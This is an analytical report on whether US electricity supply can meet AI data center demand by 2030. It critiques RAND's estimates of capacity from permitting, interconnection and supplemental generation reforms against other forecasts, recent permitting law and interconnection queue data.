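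The Niskanen Center's supply figure of 118 GW is also more generous than RAND's. Both are based on past completion rates for projects in the connection queues, but the center's description of its method mentions no deduction for plants that close. Subtracting the 44 GW of retirements inferred earlier from RAND's figures would reduce the center's figure to 74 GW. Demand would then exceed supply by 29 GW even in the low case and 123 GW in the high one.

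In *Electricity demand growth*, ICF forecasts 445 GW of new capacity by 2030, about three times the 151 GW that RAND counts on the public grid. Even so, Howland reports that ICF sees no spare capacity in PJM or ERCOT beyond 2027.

The two findings are compatible. Most of the 445 GW is solar, batteries and wind, and only about 191 GW will be available at peak, according to Windtech International. Growing demand and plant closures use up that 191 GW. ICF expects peak demand to rise 14 percent by 2030, or about 106 GW if measured from the 2025 record of 760 GW. With a 15 percent reserve, serving that growth takes about 122 GW. The American Public Power Association reports that ICF also expects the national surplus to fall from 26 GW to roughly 20 GW. Dependable supply would therefore have to grow by about 116 GW after subtracting retirements.

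Timing makes the shortage worse because about two-thirds of the 445 GW would arrive after 2027. ICF expects developers to add 68 GW in 2026 and 76 GW in 2027. Any surplus in other regions would help PJM or ERCOT little because transmission between regions is limited.

If ICF is right about 2026 and 2027, developers will complete 144 GW in those two years, nearly as much as RAND expects by 2030, and RAND's estimate of 33 GW for the public grid is much too low. But RAND expects most new plants to be in ERCOT, where ICF expects customers to need all the available capacity.

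Another forecast supports this. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* projects that ERCOT's peak demand will be 120 GW in 2030, about 25 GW above the level projected for 2026. With a 15 percent reserve, that growth would require 29 GW of capacity, almost as much as the net gain RAND estimates for the entire country's public grid.

Ascend also says that more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking a connection in ERCOT won't have matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Many of those customers will never build, though. If only 37 percent of the requested load materializes, as ERCOT assumes, new plants might cover about half of the actual demand.

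### The Department of Energy's warning

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), the source of the 104 GW retirement figure, instead simulates supply and demand hour by hour, using weather from several past years. It assumes that by 2030 data centers will add 50 GW of demand and other customers 51 GW, and that developers will build 209 GW of new capacity, only 22 GW of it firm.

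The expected hours of outages per year rose about a hundredfold with all the planned plant closures, and the risk still rose by a factor of 34 with no closures. Keeping old plants open would therefore help a great deal, but it wouldn't by itself make up for the growth in demand.

The assumptions about supply can be challenged. The department has already ordered some plants to stay open, so the scenario in which all 104 GW closes is out of date. ICF expects the public grid to gain 77 GW of new gas plants and 120 GW of batteries by 2030. The gas plants alone are more than three times the department's figure for all firm additions. The department acknowledges that grid operators and utilities have data that could improve its analysis.

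The department's model also derives from work by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. In June 2025, the independent market monitor for MISO, a grid region in the central United States, called NERC's assessment of shortage risks there flawed, according to Utility Dive. That criticism concerned a different NERC analysis, so it is only indirect evidence against the department's.

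The demand assumption errs in the other direction by being too low. The 50 GW figure was a midpoint estimate in 2025, but newer forecasts from Berkeley and BloombergNEF both imply more. Demand at those levels would make the simulated outages worse.

Larson (2026) reported in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* that NERC identified no high-risk regions for summer 2026, although analysts described this as a reprieve. But NERC warns that at least five regions, including PJM, ERCOT and MISO, could be at high risk in 2030, according to the Institute for Energy Research.

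### When 82 GW suffices

With a 15 percent reserve margin, 82 GW of dependable capacity can serve about 71 GW of growth in peak demand. The table compares it with several demand assumptions. The last column adds the 26 GW of surplus that ICF finds on the grid today. (This may count a few plants twice, because some of the projects in RAND's data have probably opened since.)

| Demand assumption | Growth in peak demand | Capacity needed | Balance with 82 GW | Balance with today's surplus added |
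|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, at EPRI's 50 GW | 50 GW | 58 GW | +24 GW | +50 GW |
| Data centers only, at BloombergNEF's increase | 71 GW | 82 GW | 0 | +26 GW |
| Lowest data center projection used by the Niskanen Center, plus 51 GW of other growth | 84 GW | 97 GW | −15 GW | +11 GW |
| U.S. Department of Energy's assumptions | 101 GW | 116 GW | −34 GW | −8 GW |
| Berkeley's main estimate, plus 51 GW of other growth | 115 GW | 132 GW | −50 GW | −24 GW |
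| Utility forecasts, less 25 GW | 141 GW | 162 GW | −80 GW | −54 GW |
| Utility forecasts as published | 166 GW | 191 GW | −109 GW | −83 GW |

82 GW is enough for AI if AI gets nearly all of it. It is also just enough for the whole increase in data center demand that BloombergNEF forecasts, if no other customers need more power at the peak. Once demand from homes, factories and electric cars grows by 51 GW, data centers can add only about 20 GW, or 43 GW counting today's surplus. Berkeley's main estimate is well above both limits, and even its lowest, about 46 GW, is slightly above the higher one.

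The 51 GW for other customers may be too low. Using NERC's forecasts, Smith and colleagues calculate that electricity use outside data centers will grow by 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030, or more than 100 GW on average. Data centers would then account for only a third of the growth in electricity use, and the shortage would be larger than most of the table shows.

A larger supply would change the result as much as lower demand would. If the public grid gained the 116 GW implied by ICF's figures instead of RAND's 33 GW, adding RAND's behind-the-meter capacity would bring the total to about 165 GW. That would cover the demand in every row except the last, and adding today's surplus would just about cover that one too. These are national totals, though, so PJM or ERCOT could still have a shortage.

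Data centers also have to be connected to the supply. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centers in a year, but adding 71 GW by 2030 means connecting about 14 GW a year. At the record rate, the grid would connect 50 GW in five years, and the other 21 GW would need its own power. RAND's 49 GW behind the meter could supply that, but only where the equipment is at the new data centers and can run around the clock.

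RAND's supply estimate of 82 GW would probably fall short by 50 to 80 GW, or by 24 to 54 GW after using up today's surplus. RAND hopes to gain another 92 to 297 GW from reforms, and even the low end of that range would close the gap if the new capacity were in the right places.

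## How did RAND conclude that reforms could add 92 to 297 GW?

RAND began with a list of 66 barriers to expanding the power supply, drawn from published studies and discussions with experts. The researchers narrowed the list to 17, grouped those into four clusters, and estimated how much capacity reforms in each cluster could add by 2030. The range of 92 to 297 GW is the sum of the four estimates.

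### From 66 barriers to 17

RAND shortlisted barriers that policymakers could probably address by 2030 and that the federal government could meaningfully help address. These criteria excluded nearly three-quarters of the full list. They suit a report aimed mainly at federal officials, but they limit the total to capacity that the federal government could help add within a few years.

The 2030 deadline rules out most new long-distance power lines. New transmission often takes 10 to 12 years to complete, according to the Niskanen Center's *Accelerating Speed to Power* (2025). On that schedule, a line proposed today would open in 2036 at the earliest. That is probably why RAND's transmission cluster covers only better use of existing lines.

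Barriers that only states or local governments can remove don't meet the other condition. Energy Innovation's *Clean Energy Is The Cheapest Way To Meet Rising Demand* names governors, state legislatures, utility regulators and local governments as the key decision-makers on obstacles to new plants, including state and local permits. If a county refuses to allow a solar farm, a faster federal review won't get it built. Community opposition can delay renewable projects for years, according to *AI for AI* (2026), a study of how to build power supplies for data centers. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that such opposition also threatens data centers, even high-profile ones backed by large technology companies.

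The division between state and federal authority can change. RMI notes that there has historically been no federal standard for connecting large customers, but that the Department of Energy has now directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to begin writing rules for it. This wouldn't raise RAND's total, because connecting data centers faster adds demand and, as RMI points out, makes new generation more urgent.

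None of the four clusters covers equipment shortages, because RAND examines supply chains in a separate report. Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, who presented the 66 barriers to the department in December 2025, named supply chains alongside permitting and regulation as limits on new construction before 2030. The omission could matter a lot for gas plants, because lead times for new turbines have reached five to seven years, according to *AI for AI*. A developer who secures a permit and a grid connection in 2027 still can't open a gas plant by 2030 unless the turbines are already on order.

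### From an action to gigawatts

For each cluster, RAND built a logic model, a step-by-step account of how a program is supposed to produce its results. The *Program Evaluation Framework Checklist for Step 2* from CDC, the US public health agency, distinguishes activities (what the program's staff do), outputs (what they directly produce) and outcomes (what changes as a result). It also lists moderators, which are circumstances outside the program's control. RAND's models identify who must act, what they must do, and the outputs and outcomes that should follow. RAND has also used logic models outside energy. In *The Role of Logic Modeling in a Collaborative and Iterative Research Process*, Greenfield, Shelton and Balkovich drew lessons from its use of them with the Federal Voting Assistance Program.

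The September 2025 commentary from RAND contains enough figures to trace one such chain:

1. Grid operators hire temporary staff or outsource some of their interconnection studies.
2. They finish the studies sooner, and the backlog shrinks.
3. Fewer developers give up, so the share of projects that reach completion rises by five percentage points.
4. The extra plants provide 26 GW of available capacity, which raises the net total from about 32 GW to 58 GW.

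The last step follows from RAND's figure of about 5 GW per percentage point, but the third step is an assumption. RAND writes that 26 GW may become available "if" completion rates rise by up to five points, and the commentary contains no evidence that extra staff would raise them by five points instead of one. A one-point rise would yield about 5 GW.

New generation takes three to four years to go from interconnection request to commercial operation, according to the Niskanen Center. A developer who applies in early 2027 would finish in 2030 or 2031, so most of the added capacity by 2030 has to come from projects already in the queue or from plants that can skip much of the process.

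At 5 GW per percentage point, the 65 to 130 GW that RAND expects from interconnection reforms would require completion rates to rise by 13 to 26 points. More staff alone would hardly achieve that. The reforms also include surplus interconnection, which lets a new plant share an existing plant's grid connection, and easier replacement of old generators at the same site. RAND must be counting heavily on plants that use these routes to skip the interconnection queue.

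### Adding the four ranges

The table gives RAND's estimates, with the difference between the low and high ends in the last column.

| Cluster | Example of a reform | Low | High | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting delays | Shared environmental reviews for similar projects | 16 GW | 54 GW | 38 GW |
| Interconnection processes | Wider use of surplus interconnection | 65 GW | 130 GW | 65 GW |
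| Underutilized transmission | Incentives for grid-enhancing technologies | 0 GW | 7+ GW | 7+ GW |
| Supplemental generation | Rules that let backup generators support the grid | 11 GW | 106 GW | 95 GW |
| Sum | | 92 GW | 297 GW | 205 GW |

The ranges sum exactly to RAND's total at both ends if "7+" is counted as 7, so RAND appears to have added them without adjusting for overlap. Interconnection supplies 71 percent of the low total but only 44 percent of the high one. Supplemental generation rises from 12 percent to 36 percent and accounts for nearly half of the difference between 92 and 297 GW, so a better estimate of it could narrow the range the most.

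Simply adding up the gains from easing each barrier is hard to reconcile with what RAND calls a central finding of the report, that the barriers are interconnected. RAND says, for example, that streamlined permitting will have limited benefit if interconnection remains backlogged. A plant needs both a permit and a connection, so the gain from easing one barrier depends on how severe the other is.

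Suppose developers propose 100 GW of plants. Half get permits, and 30 percent of those also get connected, so 15 GW is built. If reforms raise the first share to 80 percent, developers build 24 GW, a gain of 9 GW. If reforms instead raise the second share to 50 percent, they build 25 GW, a gain of 10 GW. With both reforms they build 40 GW, and the gain is 25 GW, or 6 GW more than the two separate gains combined. In general:

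$$\text{Gain} = Q\,(q\,\Delta p + p\,\Delta q + \Delta p\,\Delta q)$$

Here $Q$ is the proposed capacity, $p$ is the share that gets permits, $q$ is the share of permitted plants that get connected, and $\Delta p$ and $\Delta q$ are the improvements. The first two terms are the gains from each reform alone. The third is the extra 6 GW that requires both reforms.

If RAND estimated each cluster assuming the other barriers stay in place, its sum leaves out the third term and is too low. If it assumed the other barriers were already gone, each cluster's estimate includes the third term, so the sum counts that term more than once and is too high. In the example, permitting reform would then be worth 15 GW and interconnection reform 16 GW, for a total of 31 GW when the true gain is 25 GW. The researchers don't specify in RAND's summary which assumption they made, so we can't tell from the interaction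 alone whether 92 to 297 GW is too high or too low.

Other kinds of interaction mostly reduce the total. RAND suggests that grid-enhancing technologies could speed up interconnection, so the same new plant might count toward two clusters. A gas generator installed at a data center could count toward both permitting and supplemental generation. Reforms can also require the same engineers. According to *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*, the priority lanes that FERC has proposed for large customers divert study resources from the standard queue, and the resulting delays could cause more developers to withdraw from that queue.

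### How likely are the two ends?

Adding all the low ends and all the high ends also assumes that the four clusters turn out well or badly together. If they were independent, a disappointing result in one would often be offset by a good result in another. Treating the ranges as symmetric and equally reliable, the usual way to combine them is to add the midpoints and take the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths:

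$$194.5 \pm \sqrt{19^2 + 32.5^2 + 3.5^2 + 47.5^2} \approx 194.5 \pm 61 \text{ GW}$$

Treating the clusters as independent gives about 134 to 255 GW. They aren't really independent, since the same federal agencies would carry out many of the reforms and the same shortages of equipment and skilled workers would slow them down. A fair range is therefore wider than this one but narrower than RAND's 92 to 297 GW, which is reasonably cautious in this respect.

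Even for its low estimate of 92 GW, RAND assumes that policymakers act "quickly and in a coordinated way". If they adopt only some of the reforms, or don't adopt them until 2029, the gain by 2030 could be far smaller.

RAND's high estimate of 297 GW looks ambitious next to other forecasts. It is two and a half times the 118 GW that the Niskanen Center expects from all new plants by 2030, and it would be in addition to the capacity RAND already expects developers to finish.

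### Emergency backup and new plants

The supplemental generation cluster includes backup generators that would run only in emergencies. They can substitute for a new power plant for an hour or two on a hot August evening, but they provide very little energy over a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes a similar arrangement in which data centers would cut their power use by an average of 25 percent for two hours at a time, totaling fewer than 200 hours a year.

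Running 106 GW of supplemental generation for 200 hours would produce about 21 TWh, less than 5 percent of the 457 TWh increase that Berkeley Lab expects in data centers' annual electricity use. Existing plants would have to produce much of the rest by running during hours when they are now idle.

This can work well as long as shortages are brief. But as more round-the-clock data centers connect, the hours of shortage increase, backup generators have to run longer, and eventually the region needs new power plants. Without this cluster, RAND's total is 81 to 191 GW. Removing the whole cluster slightly overcorrects, because it also includes on-site generators that could run more often.

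### Nameplate or accredited?

RAND's summary calls the gains "additional capacity" without specifying whether they are nameplate or accredited. The full report's title refers to "net available power capacity", and the researchers chose the barriers that most directly constrain it, which suggests they mean dependable capacity. RAND's September 2025 commentary also called the gains from similar reforms "available capacity". One of those gains, 64 GW from connecting highly accredited projects first, is close to the low-end estimate of 65 GW for interconnection, although that could be a coincidence.

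However, RAND describes only the supplemental generation gains as "effective" capacity, which could mean that it measured the other clusters differently. The figures are still probably accredited, but the summary leaves this unclear.

The difference could change whether reforms would meet demand. If the permitting and interconnection figures are nameplate capacity, and planners credit the new plants at 51 percent of it, the average inferred earlier, the total falls to between 52 and 207 GW. The low end would then barely cover the smallest shortfall estimated above, 50 GW, whereas the original 92 GW would cover even the largest, 80 GW.

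### Adding the gains to the 82 GW

RAND seems to intend the gains to be added to the 82 GW. In the commentary, it added 26 GW from higher completion rates to its earlier estimate of net available capacity. If the new ranges are accredited, the same addition gives 174 to 379 GW by 2030.

Some equipment might be counted twice. The 82 GW already includes equipment behind the meter, and the reforms would encourage data centers to use on-site generation during emergencies. A gas turbine that a developer already plans to install could therefore be in both figures. Backup diesel generators are less of a problem, because letting them support the grid would make new use of existing machines.

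A rough way to test whether the total is achievable is to estimate how much more capacity developers would have to complete on the public grid. Permitting and interconnection reforms together account for 81 to 184 GW of the total. If all of that is dependable capacity from the roughly 1,000 GW pool of projects inferred earlier, and planners credit it at 51 percent of nameplate, developers would have to complete 159 to 361 GW of nameplate capacity on top of the 151 GW already expected. That would be 31 to 51 percent of the pool, compared with about 15 percent now. The historical rate in ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, is about 30 percent, so even the low end would require the whole country to match it.

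That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because surplus interconnection could bring in plants from outside the pool, and reforms that favor gas and batteries would yield more dependable capacity from each gigawatt built. ICF's forecast of 445 GW of new nameplate capacity is also well above the 310 GW that the low end implies. If ICF is right, much of what RAND attributes to reform would happen anyway, so RAND's gains apply to its own 82 GW forecast and can't simply be added to a more optimistic one.

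## What would faster permitting add?

RAND estimates that faster permitting could add 16 to 54 GW by 2030. The low end is plausible, especially since a law signed in December 2026 adopts much of what RAND recommends. The high end is much harder to believe, because most planned solar farms and batteries never face a long federal review, and a project that starts one in 2027 will probably open after 2030.

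### One project's approvals

Suppose a developer wants to build a large solar farm with batteries on federal land in Nevada and connect it to the grid with a 40-mile power line across federal, state and private land. The developer first asks the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, for a right-of-way, or permission to build there.

Before deciding, the bureau has to study the project's effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), an agency normally writes a full environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects, and a shorter environmental assessment if it expects none or doesn't know. It can skip both if the project fits a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally does little harm. A big solar farm on open desert would probably need the full statement.

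*Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the engineering trade group ACEC, says an environmental impact statement takes more than 4.5 years on average. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality put recent statements at 2.8 years and 661 pages, according to E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*. The council's figure is the better guide for a project starting now, since the longer one probably reflects older reviews. Both times exceed the two-year limit Congress set in 2023, and the page count exceeds its 150-page limit.

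The bureau can't grant the right-of-way until the review is complete, so that approval comes after the statement is finished. If the site affects a protected species or a wetland, other federal agencies must also sign off. They can work at the same time as the bureau, but the process takes longer if one agency has to wait for another's findings.

State and local officials decide whether to approve the parts of the line outside federal land, and the developer negotiates access with private landowners. This can happen during the federal review, but if a county objects and the developer moves the line, the bureau may have to study the new route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Barriers to Building* describes large transmission projects whose developers spend a decade or more settling routes, negotiating with landowners, and going through reviews and lawsuits.

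The table shows when the solar farm could open if the developer applied in January 2027. It assumes two years of construction and that every other approval arrives during the federal review.

| Type of federal review | Length of review | Opening date |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement, at the recent average | 2.8 years | Late 2031 |
| Impact statement, at the legal limit | 2 years | Early 2031 |
| Environmental assessment, at the legal limit | 1 year | Early 2030 |

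Only the shorter assessment gets the project finished by 2030. Even then, the developer gains nothing if the grid connection isn't ready until 2031.

### How RAND's remedies would save time

RAND recommends planning energy sites on federal land, using programmatic environmental reviews more widely, and improving coordination between agencies. It gives a single range of 16 to 54 GW for these measures combined, so we can't tell how much each would add.

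With planned sites, federal agencies would choose suitable land and settle conflicts over wildlife or military use before any developer applied. A developer would also deal with one landlord instead of dozens. But building on federal land generally triggers federal review, which a solar farm on private land can often avoid. Moving projects onto federal land therefore saves time only if the reviews there are short.

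Programmatic reviews could shorten the reviews of individual projects. An agency studies a whole region or type of project once, and later reviews rely on that work and cover only what is specific to each site. The solar farm in Nevada might then need an assessment instead of a full statement, and so open almost two years sooner. But a programmatic review can itself take years, so those begun in 2027 would help few projects by 2030, and existing ones are more useful. The Bureau of Land Management has already designated zones for solar and wind projects on public land, partly to speed up approvals.

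Better coordination would let steps overlap. If three agencies each take a year, a developer waits three years when they work in sequence but only one when they start together. The government has tried this through FAST-41, a program in which agencies align their reviews of large projects, and through another program that made the Department of Energy the lead agency for transmission permits. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that such reforms have so far fallen short, partly because agencies lack staff.

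### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what agencies have to study in environmental reviews. It held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency reviewing a railway to carry oil out of Utah didn't have to analyze the effects of separate projects, such as new drilling, and that judges should defer to agencies on how much detail a review needs. This should make reviews harder to overturn. It should also make them shorter, because agencies often add pages to protect themselves in court. The Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations, leaving each agency to rely on its own procedures.

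Presidents of both parties have used executive orders to speed up data center development. The Biden White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) treated power and permitting as a matter of American competitiveness in AI, and a January 2025 order told the Energy and Defense departments to find federal sites for AI data centers. In July 2025, President Trump replaced that order with one covering data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. The new order still called for using federal land, and it told agencies to look for categorical exclusions that could apply. It favored gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants over wind and solar.

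An executive order can't change the deadlines for lawsuits or exempt projects from a statute, so the larger changes had to come from Congress. The House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten NEPA reviews, in December 2025. Congress eventually passed a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026), and the House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1 (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure*, 2026). Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

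The law tightens agency deadlines and exempts projects from NEPA when federal involvement is limited, and it overlaps closely with RAND's remedies. The amended text from November, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has sections on programmatic reviews and on "timely and unified" federal reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the September version requires other agencies to accept the lead agency's decision about how deep a review should go. That version gives agencies 180 days to rewrite their procedures. If the final law kept that deadline, the new rules may not be in place until June 2027.

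The bill generally requires opponents to sue within 150 days of an approval, down from six years. This may save less time than it seems to, because opponents already try to sue as quickly as possible, as Bookbinder (2026), a critic of the bill, points out in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*. The bill also sends cases straight to a federal appeals court, which could save more time by removing a round of litigation.

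Bookbinder nevertheless argues that the bill effectively repeals NEPA, while granting that it makes renewable projects easier to permit and improves transmission policy. Environmental law scholars made a similar case to senators in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter objecting to twelve provisions, including what they called a fast lane for gas-powered data centers. They think the climate benefits would be modest and distant, while the harm to wetlands and nearby communities would be immediate. These are serious objections, but they don't show that the bill will fail to speed up construction. The scholars expect it to encourage more gas plants, which would add to RAND's total.

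### Is federal review the main delay?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* (2026) that the binding constraints are federal, because NEPA applies to any project with federal involvement and no state can coordinate an interstate line alone. The America First Policy Institute's *Building Energy Dominance* (2026) also blames permitting delay, which it calls a "hidden tax" on building.

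The argument for faster permitting is strong for long power lines, but few of the lines that still need approval will open by 2030. It is much weaker for the power plants that could open by then. According to the Federation of American Scientists, solar and storage projects rarely trigger the major federal environmental laws and mostly need state permits. These projects made up about four-fifths of the capacity in the connection queues at the end of 2023. In a 2024 Berkeley Lab survey that the federation cites, developers ranked the delays and costs of connecting to the grid above permitting as reasons for cancelling or postponing projects.

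Local rules are a more common obstacle for these projects. About a fifth of US counties formally restrict clean energy, and the new law leaves most zoning decisions to them. But New York and Massachusetts let state bodies override local opposition to large projects. Arizona moved one kind of permit online, which cut the time needed by 91 percent and required no new federal law.

Faster reviews also wouldn't have helped wind projects that the federal government blocked after they had passed review. The Trump administration canceled the approved Lava Ridge wind farm in Idaho and ordered fully permitted offshore wind projects to stop work (Jaramillo, 2026, *When "No Permit Needed" Becomes Permanent*).

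Congress tried to address this by making permits harder to revoke. Under the September version, agencies can revoke or alter a developer's permit only in cases such as fraud, a violation of law or an urgent new threat. If an agency can't prove that an exception applies, it owes the developer 25 to 50 percent of the developer's costs. The protection covers only permits in effect on or after September 16, 2026, so it probably came too late for Lava Ridge.

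The permitting law could help permitted wind and solar projects survive, including some that RAND already counts in its 82 GW. But developers must first get a permit, and an unsympathetic administration can be slow to issue one. Portuondo (2026) reported in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the bill's negotiators, wanted more renewable projects, which Trump has been reluctant to support. How agencies apply the law will therefore affect which plants benefit.

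### Opposition to data centers

Local opposition to data centers themselves has grown quickly. In a poll by the energy news site Heatmap, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026). Communities blocked or delayed at least 106 projects in the first half of 2026 (Liu, Thornton and Stock, *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, 2026). In November, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict development, including at least 17 outright bans.

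The new law can do little about this because most data centers sit on private land and need state and local approval. Many already avoid one important federal permit. Willson (2026) reported in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that a court ruling narrowing the Clean Water Act had let new data centers move faster through federal permitting.

Unlike blocking a solar farm, which reduces the power supply that RAND estimates, blocking a data center mainly reduces demand. This leaves more power for everyone else, although it also removes any generators the owner planned to install on the site. Local bans on data centers could therefore make a national power shortage less likely while making it harder for AI companies to expand.

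### How realistic is 54 GW?

Faster permitting mostly adds capacity by letting plants open earlier. A plant that opens in 2030 instead of 2032 adds its full dependable capacity to RAND's 2030 total, even though it would have been built anyway.

ICF's forecast offers a rough check on RAND's estimates. It implies that new plants will add an average of about 38 GW of dependable capacity a year through 2030, so bringing every plant online a year earlier would raise the 2030 total by roughly that much. But solar and storage projects make up about four-fifths of the queue, and they may gain little from faster federal reviews. In that case, speeding up the other projects by one year would add only about 8 GW. Speeding them up by two years would add about 15 GW, close to RAND's low estimate.

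This probably understates the gain somewhat. Some solar farms do need federal land, state reforms could help the others, and faster approvals would save a few projects that developers would otherwise abandon. Even so, the gain would fall far short of 54 GW. Supplying that much would take about 68 GW of gas plants at PJM's accreditation value, nearly as much as the 77 GW of new gas that ICF expects in total by 2030. Most of the turbines for those plants would already have to be on order.

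## Why does connecting new plants take so long, and what would speed it up?

New plants wait years for a connection mainly because grid operators must first work out which lines need upgrading, and the answer changes whenever another developer drops out. RAND estimates that reforming the process could add 65 to 130 GW by 2030. The low end is possible if several reforms succeed together, but the high end would require nearly all of them to reach their full potential within about three years.

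### From application to operation

A developer starts by applying to the grid operator, paying a deposit and showing that it controls the site. The operator groups the application with others, and engineers model the grid with all the proposed plants running to find lines or transformers that would overload. They then decide what new equipment the grid needs and assign its cost to the developers, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025). Developers who accept their share sign an interconnection agreement, and construction of the plants and the upgrades can begin.

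In a talk also titled *Queued Up*, Seel (2025) says regulators designed this process in 2003 for a system of fewer, larger plants. It works badly when hundreds of projects apply at once and most later withdraw.

Suppose four developers each propose a 250 MW plant in the same area, and together the plants would overload a line. Replacing the line costs $200 million, so each developer owes $50 million, or $200 per kilowatt of capacity. One of them loses its financing and withdraws, so the operator has to repeat the study. If the line still needs replacing, the other three now owe $267 per kilowatt. A second developer can't afford that and also withdraws. The operator then has to run the study again to find out whether the last two owe $400 per kilowatt, or nothing because the old line can carry two plants.

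The costs in this example are realistic. *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026), by the renewable energy trade group ACORE, reports a median upgrade cost of $375 per kilowatt in a recent study by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains. Building a solar farm costs about $1,600 per kilowatt, so upgrades at that price add almost a quarter to the cost. ACORE also cites research on plants seeking full grid service, in which the median cost was $34 per kilowatt for those that succeeded and $235 for those that withdrew.

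Many developers can't find out what it would cost to connect at a particular site without applying, so they enter the queue partly to get a price. If the price is too high they leave, and each departure can raise the price for other developers.

### How long is the queue?

At the end of 2025, US interconnection queues held 2,061 GW of proposed generation and storage, 1.5 times the capacity of all the large plants then operating. The queue total was 10 percent lower than a year earlier and 21 percent lower than at the end of 2023.

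Still, the median time from application to opening grew from 3.2 years for plants that opened in 2015 to 5.1 years for those that opened in 2025. The Niskanen Center's figure of three to four years, quoted earlier, now fits only some technologies. The table shows ACORE's medians and when a developer who applied in January 2027 would finish at the same pace.

| Type of plant | Median wait | Opening date |
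|---|---|---|
| Gas | 3.4 years | Mid-2030 |
| Batteries | 3.6 years | Mid-2030 |
| Solar | 5.9 years | Late 2032 |
| Wind, or solar with batteries | 7.1 years | Early 2034 |

The wait also depends on the region. *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, by the energy data company Enverus, puts the average time to reach construction at 2.9 years in ERCOT and over seven years in California and New York.

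By the end of 2025, developers had completed 13 percent of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2020 and withdrawn 75 percent. The rest was still waiting. More than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement, according to the American Public Power Association.

In its figures, projects with a draft or signed agreement total 536 GW. If 40 percent of that capacity is withdrawn, about 320 GW will remain, over twice the 151 GW of new plants that RAND expects on the public grid by 2030. Some of these projects will open after 2030, and those with only a draft agreement probably drop out more often than those with a signed one. Still, the remaining capacity supports ICF's view that developers will build more than RAND expects.

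The mix of projects in the queues is also shifting toward plants that planners can count on more. Gas capacity rose 86 percent in 2025, to 253 GW, while solar, wind and storage all fell. At the PJM accreditation values used earlier, the average project now counts for about 41 percent of its nameplate capacity, up from 37 percent at the end of 2023.

A shorter queue is only weak evidence that connections are getting faster. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes many of the 2025 withdrawals to changes in federal tax credits and to deadlines that required large groups of projects in the central states to commit or leave. PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), but PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it worked through the backlog. When it reopened, developers applied to connect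 811 projects totaling 220 GW, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*.

### Two ways around the queue

RAND's two main shortcuts both reuse existing connections. With surplus interconnection, a new plant or battery shares an existing plant's connection, using whatever capacity the older plant leaves idle. Their combined output can't exceed the original limit, so the grid rarely needs major upgrades. Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Harness Power Plants’ Unused Capacity, States Can Turn to Surplus Interconnection* (2026) estimates that connecting this way takes months instead of years.

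Generator replacement lets a new plant take over the connection rights of one that is closing. The utility Xcel Energy is using it for its Sherco Energy Hub in Minnesota. According to Energy Innovation's *What Is Surplus Interconnection*, the process was fast enough for Xcel to break ground before a July 2026 deadline for federal tax credits.

A 500 MW gas plant that runs only when demand is high and averages 10 percent of its maximum output generates 0.44 TWh a year and leaves its grid connection mostly idle. Such plants are common. In Virginia, 61 percent of thermal capacity averages less than 15 percent of its maximum output, according to the *Virginia Factsheet* on surplus interconnection.

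Now a developer adds a 500 MW solar farm next door. If its output averages a quarter of its capacity, it generates 1.1 TWh a year, more than tripling the site's total. In the few hours when both plants could run at full power, the owner turns down the gas plant and saves fuel.

The solar farm adds far less at the peak, because the site can deliver only

$$\min(G + S,\ 500\ \text{MW})$$

where $G$ is the gas plant's output and $S$ is the output of the newcomer. On the August evening when the grid is under most strain, the gas plant is probably running flat out. It fills the connection by itself, and the newcomer can contribute only if the gas plant breaks down. Suppose that happens 20 percent of the time. The newcomer then adds a fifth of the dependable capacity it would have with a connection of its own.

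| Addition, 500 MW each | Energy added per year | Dependable capacity with its own connection | Dependable capacity when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm at the gas plant | 1.1 TWh | 70 MW | 14 MW |
| Four-hour battery at the gas plant | None | 295 MW | 59 MW |
| Four-hour battery at a 500 MW solar farm | None | 295 MW | Up to 295 MW |

(The capacity figures use PJM's values of 14 percent for solar and 59 percent for batteries, and assume that the gas plant either works perfectly or not at all.)

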